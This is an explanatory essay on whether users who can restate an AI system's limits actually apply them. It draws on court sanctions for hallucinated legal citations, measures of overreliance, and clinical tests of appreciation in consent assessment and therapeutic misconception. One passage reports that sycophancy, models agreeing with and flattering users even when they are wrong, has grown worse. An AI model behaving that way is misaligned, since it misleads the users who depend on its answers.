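# Do users appreciate the limits of AI systems they say they understand?

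## Knowing an AI system's limits and relying on it anyway

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually give correct answers but sometimes give false ones, which often read just as smoothly. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Developers disclose the problem and many users can describe it, yet people still act on the answers without checking them. Clinicians consider a similar gap when they assess whether a patient can consent to treatment or research. They distinguish understanding, which is being able to restate disclosed facts in one's own words, from appreciation, which is believing that those facts apply to one's own situation and seeing what follows from them. It is an open question whether informed users rely on unchecked AI answers because they lack appreciation.

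### Lawyers who did it twice

Court filings supply the clearest examples, because a cited case either exists or it doesn't. In April 2026 the Supreme Court of Alabama dismissed an appeal in a family dispute over two trusts. According to Justice McCool (2026) in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart*, the appellants' lawyer filed an opening brief that cited several nonexistent cases and put made-up quotations into real ones. After the other side pointed these out, the lawyer's reply brief apologised in a footnote, but only for misquoting two journal articles. The footnote blamed a first use of an AI research tool, accepted responsibility for not having checked the original texts, and promised, "The mistake will not recur." The next sentence ended in a string of citations, the second and third of which were to nonexistent cases, and the rest of the brief contained many more such citations.

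The court ordered the lawyer to pay $17,200 to the opposing party and twice the costs of the appeal, barred him from filing there again without a second lawyer's signature, and referred him to the state bar.

The footnote states the limit well: the tool misattributes quotations, so somebody has to read the originals. But it is weaker evidence of what the lawyer was thinking than it looks. Justice Cook, concurring, found the episode hard to imagine unless the lawyer was "using AI to craft the apology for having used AI", in which case he may have signed the promise without much thought. The court did not decide his state of mind, because it held that the waste was the same whether he had acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently.

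At least one other lawyer drew sanctions that same week for carrying on after a warning, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. In June 2026, Masnick's *ai hallucinations* described lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American advocacy group, who were caught citing fake cases and whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

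All this came three years after the first famous incident, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Willison (2025) wrote that he had expected the publicity around that case to "inoculate" other lawyers, but now called that assumption naive.

### What the count of cases can tell

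Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained an allegation. The total was 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly figures fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, and the fourth quarter had 117 up to that date.

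Some of that fall may be due to incomplete data. The fourth quarter was not yet eight weeks old, and at the same pace it would finish with a little over 200 decisions. Decisions also seem to reach the database late. In the spring, Charlotin told Scientific American that the number had levelled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, but the totals for both quarters of that half-year are now higher. The recent totals will probably rise too.

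Even if the decline is real, it may not mean that users have become more careful. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. When a model invents fewer cases, fewer reach a judge, even if lawyers check no more than they did before. The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A lawyer who checks only that a case exists will miss both.

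The database cannot give a rate, and Charlotin does not present it as one. It covers only people caught by a court, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. Charlotin himself thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The database also mixes people who had every reason to know the limit with people who may never have heard of it. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the file on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 entries from the United States. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only the lawyers' cases are of much use for judging what informed users do.

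Scientific papers give a better sense than court filings of how many invented references go uncaught. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Preprint moderation and journal publication had stopped only a fraction. Courts probably catch more, since the opposing side has a motive to check the references in a brief, but they are unlikely to catch everything.

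The lawyers' example therefore raises the question of whether a person can recite a stated limit and still fail to apply it to the answer on the screen, but doesn't answer it. The question also arises well outside law. *The Future of Truth* is a book about how AI is shaping public discourse, so its author had presumably heard of hallucinations. In May 2026 he acknowledged that the book contained more than half a dozen quotations that AI had fabricated or misattributed.

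### Where users meet stated limits

A stated limit is a weakness of an AI system that users have been told about, whether by its maker, a teacher or a notice in the interface. Most people encounter one as a single line near the chat box, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on people using chatbots to complete tasks. It notes that users learn from such a disclaimer that any response may need checking, but not which ones do. Of the measures in the studies it reviewed, general warnings like this had the weakest and most mixed effects.

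Developers commonly publish more detail in a model card or system card, a report released alongside a new model that describes how it did in tests and where it failed. Users have to find this report and work out which findings apply to their task. The findings also go out of date. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a news item in Russian, summarises work by Stanford researchers who tracked the known weaknesses of language models over the years. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly invent references. Three weaknesses had grown worse, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. Someone who learned the standard list of limits two years ago may now be guarding against the wrong weaknesses.

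Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that AI-tainted filings have persisted in the United States despite extensive training for lawyers, standing orders from judges and formal ethics opinions. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a case that is hard to explain by ignorance. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After he was told that the quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalize the firm.

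Disclaimers, system cards and courses give general facts about an AI system. Users can't learn from them whether a particular citation is bad, so they have to work that out themselves.

### The terms

A user understands a stated limit if she can restate it correctly in her own words. Some writers call this "comprehension". She appreciates the limit if she also recognizes that it applies to her own situation. A lawyer understands the limit but does not appreciate it if she can explain that chatbots invent cases, yet assumes that the case in front of her is real because it has a volume number and a page number. In medicine, appreciation is one of four abilities that make up decisional capacity, which is having enough of the relevant mental abilities to make a particular decision for oneself. The others are understanding, reasoning and expressing a choice. Using the concept for users of AI systems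 is a proposal, since it comes from the assessment of patients and research volunteers, and nothing in that work shows that it also applies to AI users.

Blanchard and colleagues separate three concepts that studies often treat as one. Skepticism is recognising that a particular answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the user decides. A user can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without finding an error.

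Verifying an AI system's output requires a source other than the system itself. When opposing counsel and the judge challenged the citations in *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers produced what they presented as copies of the opinions, but those came from ChatGPT too. This may have felt like checking, but it did not verify the citations because the lawyers were still relying on the system whose output was in question.

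Reliance also differs from trust. In their review of how researchers measure the two, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. Somebody may think little of a system and have to use it regardless. Three further terms describe how the behaviour turns out:

- Overreliance is accepting an answer when it is wrong.
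- Underreliance is rejecting an answer when it is right.
- Appropriate reliance is accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones, which requires telling them apart.

### One hundred answers

Suppose an AI system gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. She accepts 72 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Her overreliance is the share of wrong answers she accepted, 12 out of 20, or 60%. Her underreliance is the share of right answers she rejected, 8 out of 80, or 10%. She handled 80 answers correctly, accepting 72 right ones and rejecting 8 wrong ones.

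Now suppose a stern warning makes her more distrustful, so that she rejects a third of the answers she would otherwise have accepted, right and wrong alike. She now accepts 8 wrong answers and 48 right ones. Overreliance drops to 40%, so the warning looks successful to anyone who measures only overreliance. But underreliance rises from 10% to 40%, and she deals correctly with 60 answers instead of 80.

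| User | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Dealt with correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 80 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| The user above | 12 | 72 | 60% | 10% | 80 |
| Same user, distrustful across the board | 8 | 48 | 40% | 40% | 60 |
| Same user, better at spotting wrong answers | 8 | 72 | 40% | 10% | 84 |

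The first two rows have the same overall score in the last column, although one person accepts every answer and the other makes some effort to discriminate. The overall score therefore cannot show whether a person is telling right answers from wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis similarly point out that a user of a highly accurate system can do well merely by complying. The last two rows have identical overreliance, but the warning helped the user in only one of them.

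In the example, a user who doubts an answer rejects it, but users can often check the answer instead. If the check works, they can keep all the right answers and discard all the wrong ones, though checking takes time. For legal citations, the check is simple and fairly quick. A lawyer can look up every case and read it, without any talent for guessing which citations are false. This makes the repeat offenders a stark example, but also an unrepresentative one. A person asking a chatbot about chest pain has no comparable source to consult, so it is much less obvious what appreciating the limit would mean in practice.

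### What hangs on the difference

Disclosing an AI system's limits protects users only if understanding those limits is enough to change how they rely on the system. If it is, a developer that states the limits clearly has met its responsibility, and a user who is harmed took a known risk. Otherwise, disclosure can be complete and every user can pass a quiz on it without anyone being safer.

Courts have not relied on disclosure alone to decide who is responsible for an AI system's errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held an airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The Alabama court blamed the lawyer for negligence in checking his own work. The duty to verify the answer therefore fell on the company in one case and on the user in the other. This difference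 is easy to defend because a lawyer has a professional duty to check and a traveller asking about a fare does not. Most users of AI systems are closer to the traveller, and their main protection is a line of small print.

The remedy also depends on why people rely on the system despite its limits. Plainer wording and more courses would help people who have not understood a limit, but would do little for those who can recite it and do not connect it with the answer they are reading. They would need something that makes the connection as they read. And some users may fully appreciate the risk and decide to take it, for example because a filing is due at midnight.

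## What consent assessment means by appreciation

Doctors and courts separate knowing a fact from believing it of oneself because of patients like Mary Northern, a 72-year-old woman in Tennessee who had gangrene in both feet. Her doctors thought she would die unless they amputated, but she refused. Saks (1991) recounts in *Competency to Refuse Treatment* that the appeal court found her intelligent, lucid and articulate. But her psychiatrist reported that she tended to think her feet were black from soot or dirt, and she was adamant that they would heal. In 1978 the court ruled that she was not competent to refuse the operation.

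The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives an example, based on a real case, of an elderly woman with dementia. She can tell her surgeons that her feet are gangrenous, that they want to amputate and that they think she could die otherwise, but then she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. If the surgeons only asked her to repeat what they had told her, they would find nothing wrong. She understands the diagnosis but does not believe she has the disease.

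In the same year a Massachusetts court let another woman, Ms Candura, refuse the amputation of a gangrenous leg. According to *Constructing Competence* (Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso, 1996), the court reasoned that she accurately believed she had gangrene and would probably die without surgery. Both women turned down an operation that their doctors thought would save them, but only Candura knew that she was risking death.

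### Four abilities from American case law

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso gave this distinction its present place in medicine. Their 1988 paper, *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*, lists four skills that make up the legal standards of competence. Appelbaum's 2007 paper, *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, suggests questions a doctor can use to assess each skill.

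| Ability | What the doctor asks | How a patient might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a choice | Whether she has decided, and what the decision is | She keeps reversing it because of her condition |
| Understanding | What her doctor told her, in her own words | She cannot say what the treatment involves |
| Appreciation | What she believes is wrong with her, and what treatment would do for her | She repeats the diagnosis but believes she is well |
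| Reasoning | How she decided, and why one option is better than another | She cannot connect her choice with her reasons |

Appreciation and reasoning are easy to confuse. Berg and colleagues imagine a man who refuses a treatment because he believes it would shrink him to microscopic size. He does badly on appreciation because his belief is absurd, but he can still do well on reasoning because his refusal follows logically from that belief.

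Judges rarely used these four labels. Berg and colleagues used them to sort the often vague language of American cases and statutes. Courts and legislatures always required some understanding, and many also required appreciation. In a 1992 Massachusetts case, *In re Roe*, a man with schizophrenia knew the risks of taking antipsychotic drugs but denied that he was ill, so the court held that he could not appreciate the risks of going without them. In 1994, by contrast, a Wisconsin court read the state's statute as requiring only that a patient be able to express an understanding of the treatment's advantages, disadvantages and alternatives, which made one patient's denial of any illness irrelevant.

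Philosophers also disagree about how much appreciation should require. On the minimal reading, which most assessors use, a patient has to believe that the information applies to her. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that she should also grasp what it would feel like to live with each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that psychologists have found most people to be poor at predicting their own feelings. An assessor who required this deeper appreciation would declare a large part of the public incompetent.

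### Inside a MacCAT-CR interview

Researchers often use the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) to assess whether someone can consent to a study. Appelbaum and Grisso developed it and a related interview for treatment decisions, the MacCAT-T. *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* cites a review of 23 such instruments that found these two had the most empirical support.

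The interviewer rewrites the MacCAT-CR for each study. In 1999 its developers reported using it with 26 women who had recurrent depression and had joined a trial of psychotherapy without antidepressants. After an initial course of weekly sessions, the researchers would randomly assign each woman to weekly, fortnightly or monthly sessions for two years.

The interviewer begins by disclosing information about the study a portion at a time, asking the woman to put each portion into her own words. These questions cover 13 facts about the study's purpose, procedures, benefits, risks and alternatives. If an answer is vague, the interviewer asks for more detail, and can repeat the information so that a moment's inattention isn't mistaken for a failure to understand.

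The interviewer then turns to appreciation, with three questions in this study:

- Did the woman believe that the researchers had invited her mainly for her own benefit?
- Did she believe that she would see her therapist as often as the therapist thought best for her?
- What did she believe would happen if she decided to leave the study?

A yes or no answer reveals little, so the interviewer also needs the patient's reasons. For example, one of the treatment questions Appelbaum recommends is "What makes you believe it will have that effect?"

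To show reasoning, the woman compares taking part with her other options and describes how each would affect her daily life. Finally, she states her choice. In the 1999 study, the researchers did not score this last step because every woman had already agreed to take part.

Raters give each answer 2 marks if it is adequate, 1 if it is partly so and 0 if it is inadequate.

| Subscale | Questions | Range of marks |
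|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 13 | 0–26 |
| Appreciation | 3 | 0–6 |
| Reasoning | 4 | 0–8 |
| Expressing a choice | 1 | 0–2 |

According to *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias*, the interview takes about 20 minutes and has no pass mark; the assessor uses the scores as a guide. The four subscale scores stay separate, so a high score for understanding cannot make up for a low one for appreciation.

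The question of whether a woman was invited to join the study for her own benefit best illustrates what a test of recall misses. When asked about the study's purpose, she can repeat what she has just heard, that the researchers want to compare schedules of therapy, without connecting it to their reason for approaching her. To answer the question about her own invitation, she has to apply that purpose to herself, and she should then say no. If the interviewer had already told her explicitly that the invitation was not for her benefit, the question would test only her memory.

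The word "mainly" also matters. The therapy was free and came from a well-known centre, so a woman could reasonably expect to gain from it and still see that the researchers had invited her for the sake of the comparison.

On average, the women scored 23.3 out of 26 for understanding and 4.9 out of 6 for appreciation. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. This fits the idea that they measure different abilities, but the evidence is weak because there were only 26 women and most scored near the top. The reasons they gave for joining are more suggestive, since 80% mentioned getting help for their depression and about a third gave no other reason.

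Most of the lost marks came from the question about how often a woman would see her therapist, and the developers could not tell why. The researchers had told the women that, as a safety rule, anyone whose depression worsened despite the therapy would leave her assigned schedule. Some took this to mean that doing badly beforehand could influence which schedule they got. If this explains the lost marks, the problem was mainly a misunderstanding of the rule, not a lack of appreciation. The developers' other explanation was therapeutic misconception, a failure to appreciate how a trial differs from ordinary care. A low appreciation mark is therefore ambiguous until the interviewer has confirmed that the person understood the fact in question.

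A quicker option is the University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC), which has ten questions and takes less than five minutes. According to *Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials*, five of the questions concern appreciation, four understanding and one reasoning. Raters again give up to 2 marks per answer, and *A culturally adapted brief intervention for post-traumatic stress disorder* gives the usual cut-off as 14.5 out of 20.

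Unlike the MacCAT-CR, the UBACC adds its scores into one total. Someone with full marks for understanding and reasoning has 10 points and can pass with only half marks for appreciation. The labels "appreciation" and "understanding" are also used loosely. *Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials* lists whether the person has to take part if they don't want to as an appreciation question, and whether they believe the study is primarily research or treatment as an understanding question. By the definitions above, these labels seem reversed, because a volunteer can answer the first question by repeating the consent form but has to state a belief to answer the second.

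### When disagreeing with the doctor counts

A patient who rejects what her doctor tells her may be deluded, or she may just disagree. Without some way of telling these apart, a doctor could declare anybody incompetent who turned down the recommended treatment. Berg and colleagues limit failed appreciation in three ways. In substance, a belief counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It distorts reality. The patient denies something for which there is objective evidence, such as symptoms that fit the accepted criteria for a diagnosis and that other doctors confirm.
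- It comes from a disorder. She holds it rigidly, and the distortion or denial is itself a symptom.
- It affects the decision. Because of the belief, she cannot judge what accepting or refusing treatment would mean for her.

The MacCAT-T developed from a MacArthur measure that shows how an interviewer can apply these conditions. Its six questions for hospital patients covered whether the patient acknowledged her symptoms, their severity and her diagnosis, whether she thought treatment in general and one treatment in particular might help, and how likely she thought she was to improve without treatment.

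If a patient saw no benefit in treatment, the interviewer asked why, then posed a hypothetical in which that reason didn't apply. For example, if a man said he was too ill for any medicine to help, the interviewer asked him to imagine one that had helped 90% of people with problems as serious as his. If he then agreed that it might be better than nothing, he had been mistaken or pessimistic about the facts but could still respond to evidence. He got no credit only if he still denied any possible benefit. He didn't have to accept the treatment, only to recognize its potential value.

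Religious refusals are difficult cases for these conditions. In a 1987 Ohio case, *In re Milton*, a woman with uterine cancer refused treatment because she preferred faith healing. She also believed, wrongly, that an evangelist who claimed to be a faith healer was her husband. The court treated her belief in spiritual healing as separate from the delusion about her marriage and let her decide. Berg and colleagues agree with the decision because she accepted that she was ill and would probably die without treatment. But the two beliefs were harder to separate than the court suggested, because the man she thought was her husband claimed to heal by faith. Berg and colleagues concede that courts find it hard to tell delusion from religion and tend to err on the side of religion.

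A believer who expects prayer to cure her is an even harder case, because her belief contradicts the medical evidence and determines her choice. She does not fail the appreciation test, since her belief comes from a religious tradition and not from an illness.

Anorexia shows the difference between facts and values. Saks argues that a patient who calls herself fat may mean only that she weighs more than she would like to, which is a value judgement. A patient who thinks that nobody is fatter than she is, or that a single grain of food makes her swell to ten times her size, has lost touch with the facts and is incompetent. A patient who agrees that people at her weight often die but is certain that she won't falls between these two cases. She doesn't apply the general fact to herself, so she may lack appreciation if her certainty comes from her illness. If she instead accepts that she may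 die and says that she would rather be thin, an assessor who looks only at appreciation will find nothing wrong. Because of such cases, some theorists would also assess a patient's values or the authenticity of her choice.

Refusals based on minority medical opinions are easier to assess. A patient who refuses a drug because some specialists doubt that it works has evidence for her view, so she isn't distorting reality. Saks adds that nobody can be sure how a treatment will affect a particular person, so pessimism about it doesn't make a patient incompetent. Even a patient who follows one discredited doctor would normally pass, because being gullible isn't a symptom of a disorder.

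The requirement of a disorder thus excuses many false beliefs. It protects people's right to decide, which makes sense when failing the assessment means losing that right. But the requirement doesn't apply to the question about whose benefit the invitation served, so a healthy volunteer who answers it wrongly loses marks. Her lost marks reflect a gap between what she was told and what she believes about herself, while a verdict of incompetence also requires that a disorder caused the gap. Since most users of AI systems have no relevant disorder, only the wider sense of appreciation, which doesn't require one, can be carried over to them.

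### How much depends on the standard

Testing appreciation as well as understanding can change the result for many people. Berg and colleagues report on a study of hospital patients with schizophrenia, depression or angina. The study counted a score as impaired if it fell in the lowest 5% for the whole sample, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Of the 75 patients with schizophrenia, 28% were impaired on understanding and 23% on appreciation, but 45% were impaired on at least one, so only about one in twenty was impaired on both.

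Among the patients with depression, impaired appreciation was more common than impaired understanding. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* reports that 22 of the 92 were impaired on at least one ability, half of them on appreciation. Only about 5% were impaired on understanding. This matches the clinical experience of Bursztajn, Harding and colleagues, who write in *Beyond Cognition* that patients with major mood disorders can understand a medicine's benefits without appreciating them. A hopeless person may know that a drug helps most people but not believe it would help them.

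Dunn, Palmer and colleagues (2007) made the most direct comparison of standards in *Prevalence and correlates of adequate performance on a measure of abilities*. They described a hypothetical trial to 91 people aged 50 or over with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, a related illness, and gave them the MacCAT-CR. They applied three published standards to the same answers. The strictest required minimum scores for understanding, appreciation and reasoning, and 57% of the group did not meet it. The other two required a minimum score for understanding alone. Under the intermediate standard, 19% were classed as impaired, compared with 8% under the most lenient.

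The answers were the same each time, so the difference between 57% and 19% comes entirely from the choice of standard. But this doesn't isolate the effect of appreciation, because the strictest standard also adds reasoning. The threshold matters too, since results under the two standards based only on understanding still differed by more than a factor of two.

In Dunn and colleagues' study, 45 people passed the most lenient standard but failed the strictest. Nine of them were impaired only on appreciation, 15 only on reasoning and 18 on both. So if an ethics committee started from the lenient standard and added the appreciation cutpoint, another 27 people would fail, about 30% of the whole sample. If the committee had already added reasoning, only nine more people would fail when it added appreciation, or about 10%.

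None of these figures measures how many people could not decide for themselves. The trial was also imaginary, which makes appreciation especially hard to assess, because a person can hardly show that she believes the facts apply to her when she isn't joining anything. In a commentary on another study, *Willingness and Competence of Depressed and Schizophrenic Inpatients to Consent to Research*, Appelbaum (2004) notes that hypothetical choices can be odd. All the healthy volunteers in that study were willing to enter at least one of two imaginary experiments, one of which might have made them temporarily psychotic. Appelbaum suspected that they were being polite, since agreeing had no consequences for them.

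### Disputes over the appreciation standard

Saks mainly worries that assessors will use appreciation to impose their own view of the world. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin has raised a similar objection. On Saks's account, a competent patient must comprehend the information and not base her decision on "patently false" beliefs, meaning beliefs that no evidence supports. This is less demanding than requiring her to accept what the doctor says. Saks would not let a court find someone incompetent merely for denying that she is mentally ill, which is roughly what the court did in *Roe*.

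Saks argues that psychiatric diagnoses are uncertain. Psychiatrists disagree about individual patients and about what mental illness is, and a few have denied that it exists. If a reasonable expert can doubt a diagnosis, a patient who doubts it cannot be patently distorting reality. Many illnesses also come on so gradually that the patient feels much as she always has, and nobody called her ill before. Saks also warns that a state could label dissidents ill and then use their denial to justify treating them by force.

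Berg and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that their standard doesn't require a patient to accept the doctor's label. A patient who agrees that he hears voices and needs medicine to stop them can reject the word "schizophrenia" and still pass. They also object that Saks's test combines several abilities into one that is hard for a clinician to assess, and that someone still has to decide which beliefs are patently false. Saks acknowledges that this is hard to decide.

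Both sides would find Northern incompetent, and both would let a patient disagree with her doctor about whether a treatment will work. They disagree about people who deny an illness for which the main evidence is psychiatric opinion. Saks has the stronger argument there, because the assessor's own view of reality is open to dispute. With gangrene, by contrast, anyone can see that the feet are dying. An assessment of appreciation is most reliable when others can check the disclosed fact without relying on the judgement of the person who disclosed it.

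Dropping appreciation and testing only understanding would not help, because the woman who plans what she will do when her feet have healed would then be free to refuse the operation. Asking whether the patient's choice is reasonable would not help either, since that gives the assessor's values even more influence.

Another objection is that raters agree less about appreciation than about understanding. This is what you would expect, since a rater can assess understanding by comparing the person's answer with the text of the disclosure, but to assess appreciation has to judge what the person believes and whether the belief is realistic.

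Doctors assess overall competence poorly without a structured method. Appelbaum cites a study in which five physicians watched videotaped assessments and agreed no better than chance, with a kappa of 0.14 (0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement). Giving physicians specific legal standards raised kappa to 0.46. Trained raters can agree much more closely when they use the MacArthur interviews. *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time* reports a kappa above 0.946 for two such raters, although they sat in on the same interviews and the figure doesn't separate appreciation from the other abilities. In the 1999 study of depressed women, the two raters discussed and resolved their differences on the first five interviews before continuing. Practice of this kind makes raters consistent, but they could all be making the same mistakes.

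The most serious difficulty is that there is no gold standard. Researchers can compare a new blood test for an infection with a culture of the bacterium, but they have no independent way to find out whether a patient appreciates her situation. Appelbaum called such a standard "an elusive goal" in 2004, and wrote in 2007 that different instruments classify different patients as impaired. *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* reports 89% sensitivity and 100% specificity for the UBACC's cut-off. Such percentages can only measure agreement with some other judgement of capacity, which may itself be mistaken.

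Comparing scores with expert verdicts has the same problem. *Testing decision-making competency of schizophrenia participants in clinical trials* cites work by Kim and colleagues, who found that MacCAT-CR scores for understanding predicted judgements of capacity better than scores for appreciation or reasoning did. Understanding may matter most, but it is just as possible that experts pay most attention to it because it is the easiest ability to detect in an answer.

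Appelbaum, who disclosed fees from sales of the MacCAT-T materials, says doctors should combine the scores with everything else they know about the patient, and demand more of her when the likely consequences of her decision are grave. A patient refusing a life-saving amputation would need to show a firmer grasp of her situation than one refusing a minor procedure.

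## Therapeutic misconception: knowing a trial's rules and misjudging one's own place in it

People without delusions also think they are exceptions to rules they understand, and the best-documented cases come from clinical trials. In the early 1980s, Appelbaum and two colleagues, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz, interviewed patients who had joined psychiatric studies. One was a college-educated 25-year-old woman in a trial comparing two drugs and a placebo (an inactive pill) for borderline personality disorder.

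*Therapeutic Misconception*, in Psychiatric News, describes a patient who knew a great deal about the study she was in. She recognised that its purpose was to find out which treatment worked best. Without prompting, she described the three groups and mentioned that assignment would be random and double blind, so neither she nor her doctors would know which pills she got. When the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she said she had no idea, added "I hope it isn't by chance", and suggested that each patient would probably receive the medication he or she needed. When asked what "random" meant, she described a lottery, wondered aloud whether this study used one, and concluded that it did not.

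In 1982 the three researchers named this mistake therapeutic misconception. A doctor in ordinary practice chooses a drug and dose to suit the patient. In a randomised trial the drug is assigned at random, and a written protocol often fixes the dose and rules out other medicines, because otherwise the researchers could not tell whether the drug or the doctor's adjustments had made the difference. Participants therefore give up some of the care that would be tailored to them, and someone who doesn't realise this cannot weigh it when deciding whether to join.

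### What the early figures counted

The woman's interview shows that the gap exists, but the first survey figures are less clear about how common it is. In 1987 Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues, in *False hopes and best data*, reported on 88 participants in psychiatric research. Psychiatric News gives these results:

- 60% were unaware that assignment was random.
- 50% believed that their dose would change according to their clinical needs.
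- 44% did not recognise that they might get a placebo.
- 40% expected their needs to determine which treatment they got.

The first and third figures describe people who had missed or forgotten a fact, which is a failure of understanding. The last is closer to the woman's mistake. But the percentages alone don't rule out that everyone in that 40% was also among the 60% who didn't know about random assignment, in which case none of them would have been making an exception to a rule they knew.

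Some researchers objected that one would expect such confusion from psychiatric patients. Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso (2004), in *Therapeutic misconception in clinical research*, studied a much broader group of 225 people entering 44 trials at two American medical centres, for conditions including cancer, heart disease, arthritis, asthma and depression. The participants averaged 14 years of schooling, and most were interviewed on the day they signed the consent form, so poor education and fading memory are unlikely to explain much of their confusion.

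### Understanding and misconception in the same person

*Method for a Study of Therapeutic Misconception* (Grisso, 2002) describes how the team scored these interviews. The interviewer began with open-ended questions about participants' illness, how they had come to the study and what it involved, so that they would describe the study before more pointed questions could suggest an answer. Their answers showed that some did not know their treatment was part of a research project. The interviewer then asked about specifics, such as how the researchers would decide who got the study drug and whether they could change the treatment if that seemed likely to help.

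Raters first scored each interview for understanding on the MacCAT-CR scale, judging answers against the trial's consent form. They then searched its whole transcript for two mistaken beliefs. One was that the person's treatment would be tailored to her own needs in ways the trial did not allow. The other was that she could expect a benefit that was medically impossible or ruled out by the trial's design.

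The raters recorded a misconception even when someone also said things that contradicted it, since they assumed that people can hold conflicting beliefs. For example, they recorded one if someone said that her treatment was randomised and double blind but also that the researchers would tailor it to her. Under this rule, the woman in the borderline personality study would count as having the misconception, however well she defined "random".

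*Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* (Dunn, Palmer and colleagues, 2006) summarises the results. Of the 225 participants, 31% had mistaken beliefs about individualised care and 51% expected an unreasonable benefit. At least one of these beliefs was present in 62% of participants, and 46 people had both. These figures refute the objection about psychiatric patients. But they include everyone with a misconception, whatever their score for understanding, so they don't separate people who knew the rules from people who had never understood them.

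Dunn and colleagues told 87 middle-aged and older patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder about an imaginary placebo-controlled trial, then read them six true-or-false statements about whether the researchers could fit the treatment to each patient. About 69% got at least one wrong. The patients also took the MacCAT-CR, and those with more misconceptions tended to score lower on its measures of understanding, appreciation and reasoning.

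Among the 54 patients with schizophrenia, therapeutic misconception was still linked to understanding, but its links with appreciation and reasoning were no longer statistically significant. This suggests that it was not purely a failure of appreciation. At least in this group, many of the people who misjudged their place in the trial had probably not grasped its rules either.

The test itself may account for some of the errors. Patients had most trouble with the three statements whose correct answer was "false", so some may have just agreed with whatever the interviewer read out. Follow-up questions to 21 of the patients revealed real misconceptions behind wrong answers. But the patients had mild to moderate cognitive deficits and were considering a trial that none of them would join, so the pattern could differ among people like the college-educated woman.

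### What belongs in the definition

A widely used definition, which Lidz and Appelbaum published in 2002, has two steps. The participant fails to appreciate that research and treatment follow different imperatives, and therefore "inaccurately attributes therapeutic intent to research procedures". Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, list three forms that this can take:

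- Individualised care: the participant believes that the researchers will adapt the treatment to her needs.
- Purpose of the research: she doesn't realise that the trial's main aim is to gain knowledge, and thinks it is to help the people in it.
- Unrealistic benefit: she expects to gain more than she reasonably can, because she has misunderstood how the research works.

Researchers disagree about whether all three belong together. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) describes a September 2005 meeting at the University of North Carolina, where a group of researchers designing a questionnaire disagreed about how to answer a question on a study's purpose. The options were that the study was meant only to help the patients in it, only to help future patients, or to help both. Everyone rejected the first. Some thought only the second was correct, because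 a trial exists to produce knowledge and any help to participants is a side effect. Others thought helping participants could be a legitimate additional purpose, since giving someone an experimental drug may be both a test and a sensible treatment.

Experts can't agree on the right answer, so participants can hardly be blamed for giving a wrong one. Practising doctors did not all take the strict view either. Henderson and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of oncologists thought the main societal purpose of research was to ensure that participants receive state-of-the-art therapy.

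The group settled on a narrower definition. A person has a therapeutic misconception if she does not understand that "the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalizable knowledge", whether or not she may also benefit. They left out overestimated benefit because someone can understand a trial's purpose and still be too hopeful about the drug. They also drafted a list of five things that participants should understand: the scientific purpose, the procedures done only for research, the greater uncertainty, the strict protocol, and the doctor's second role as investigator.

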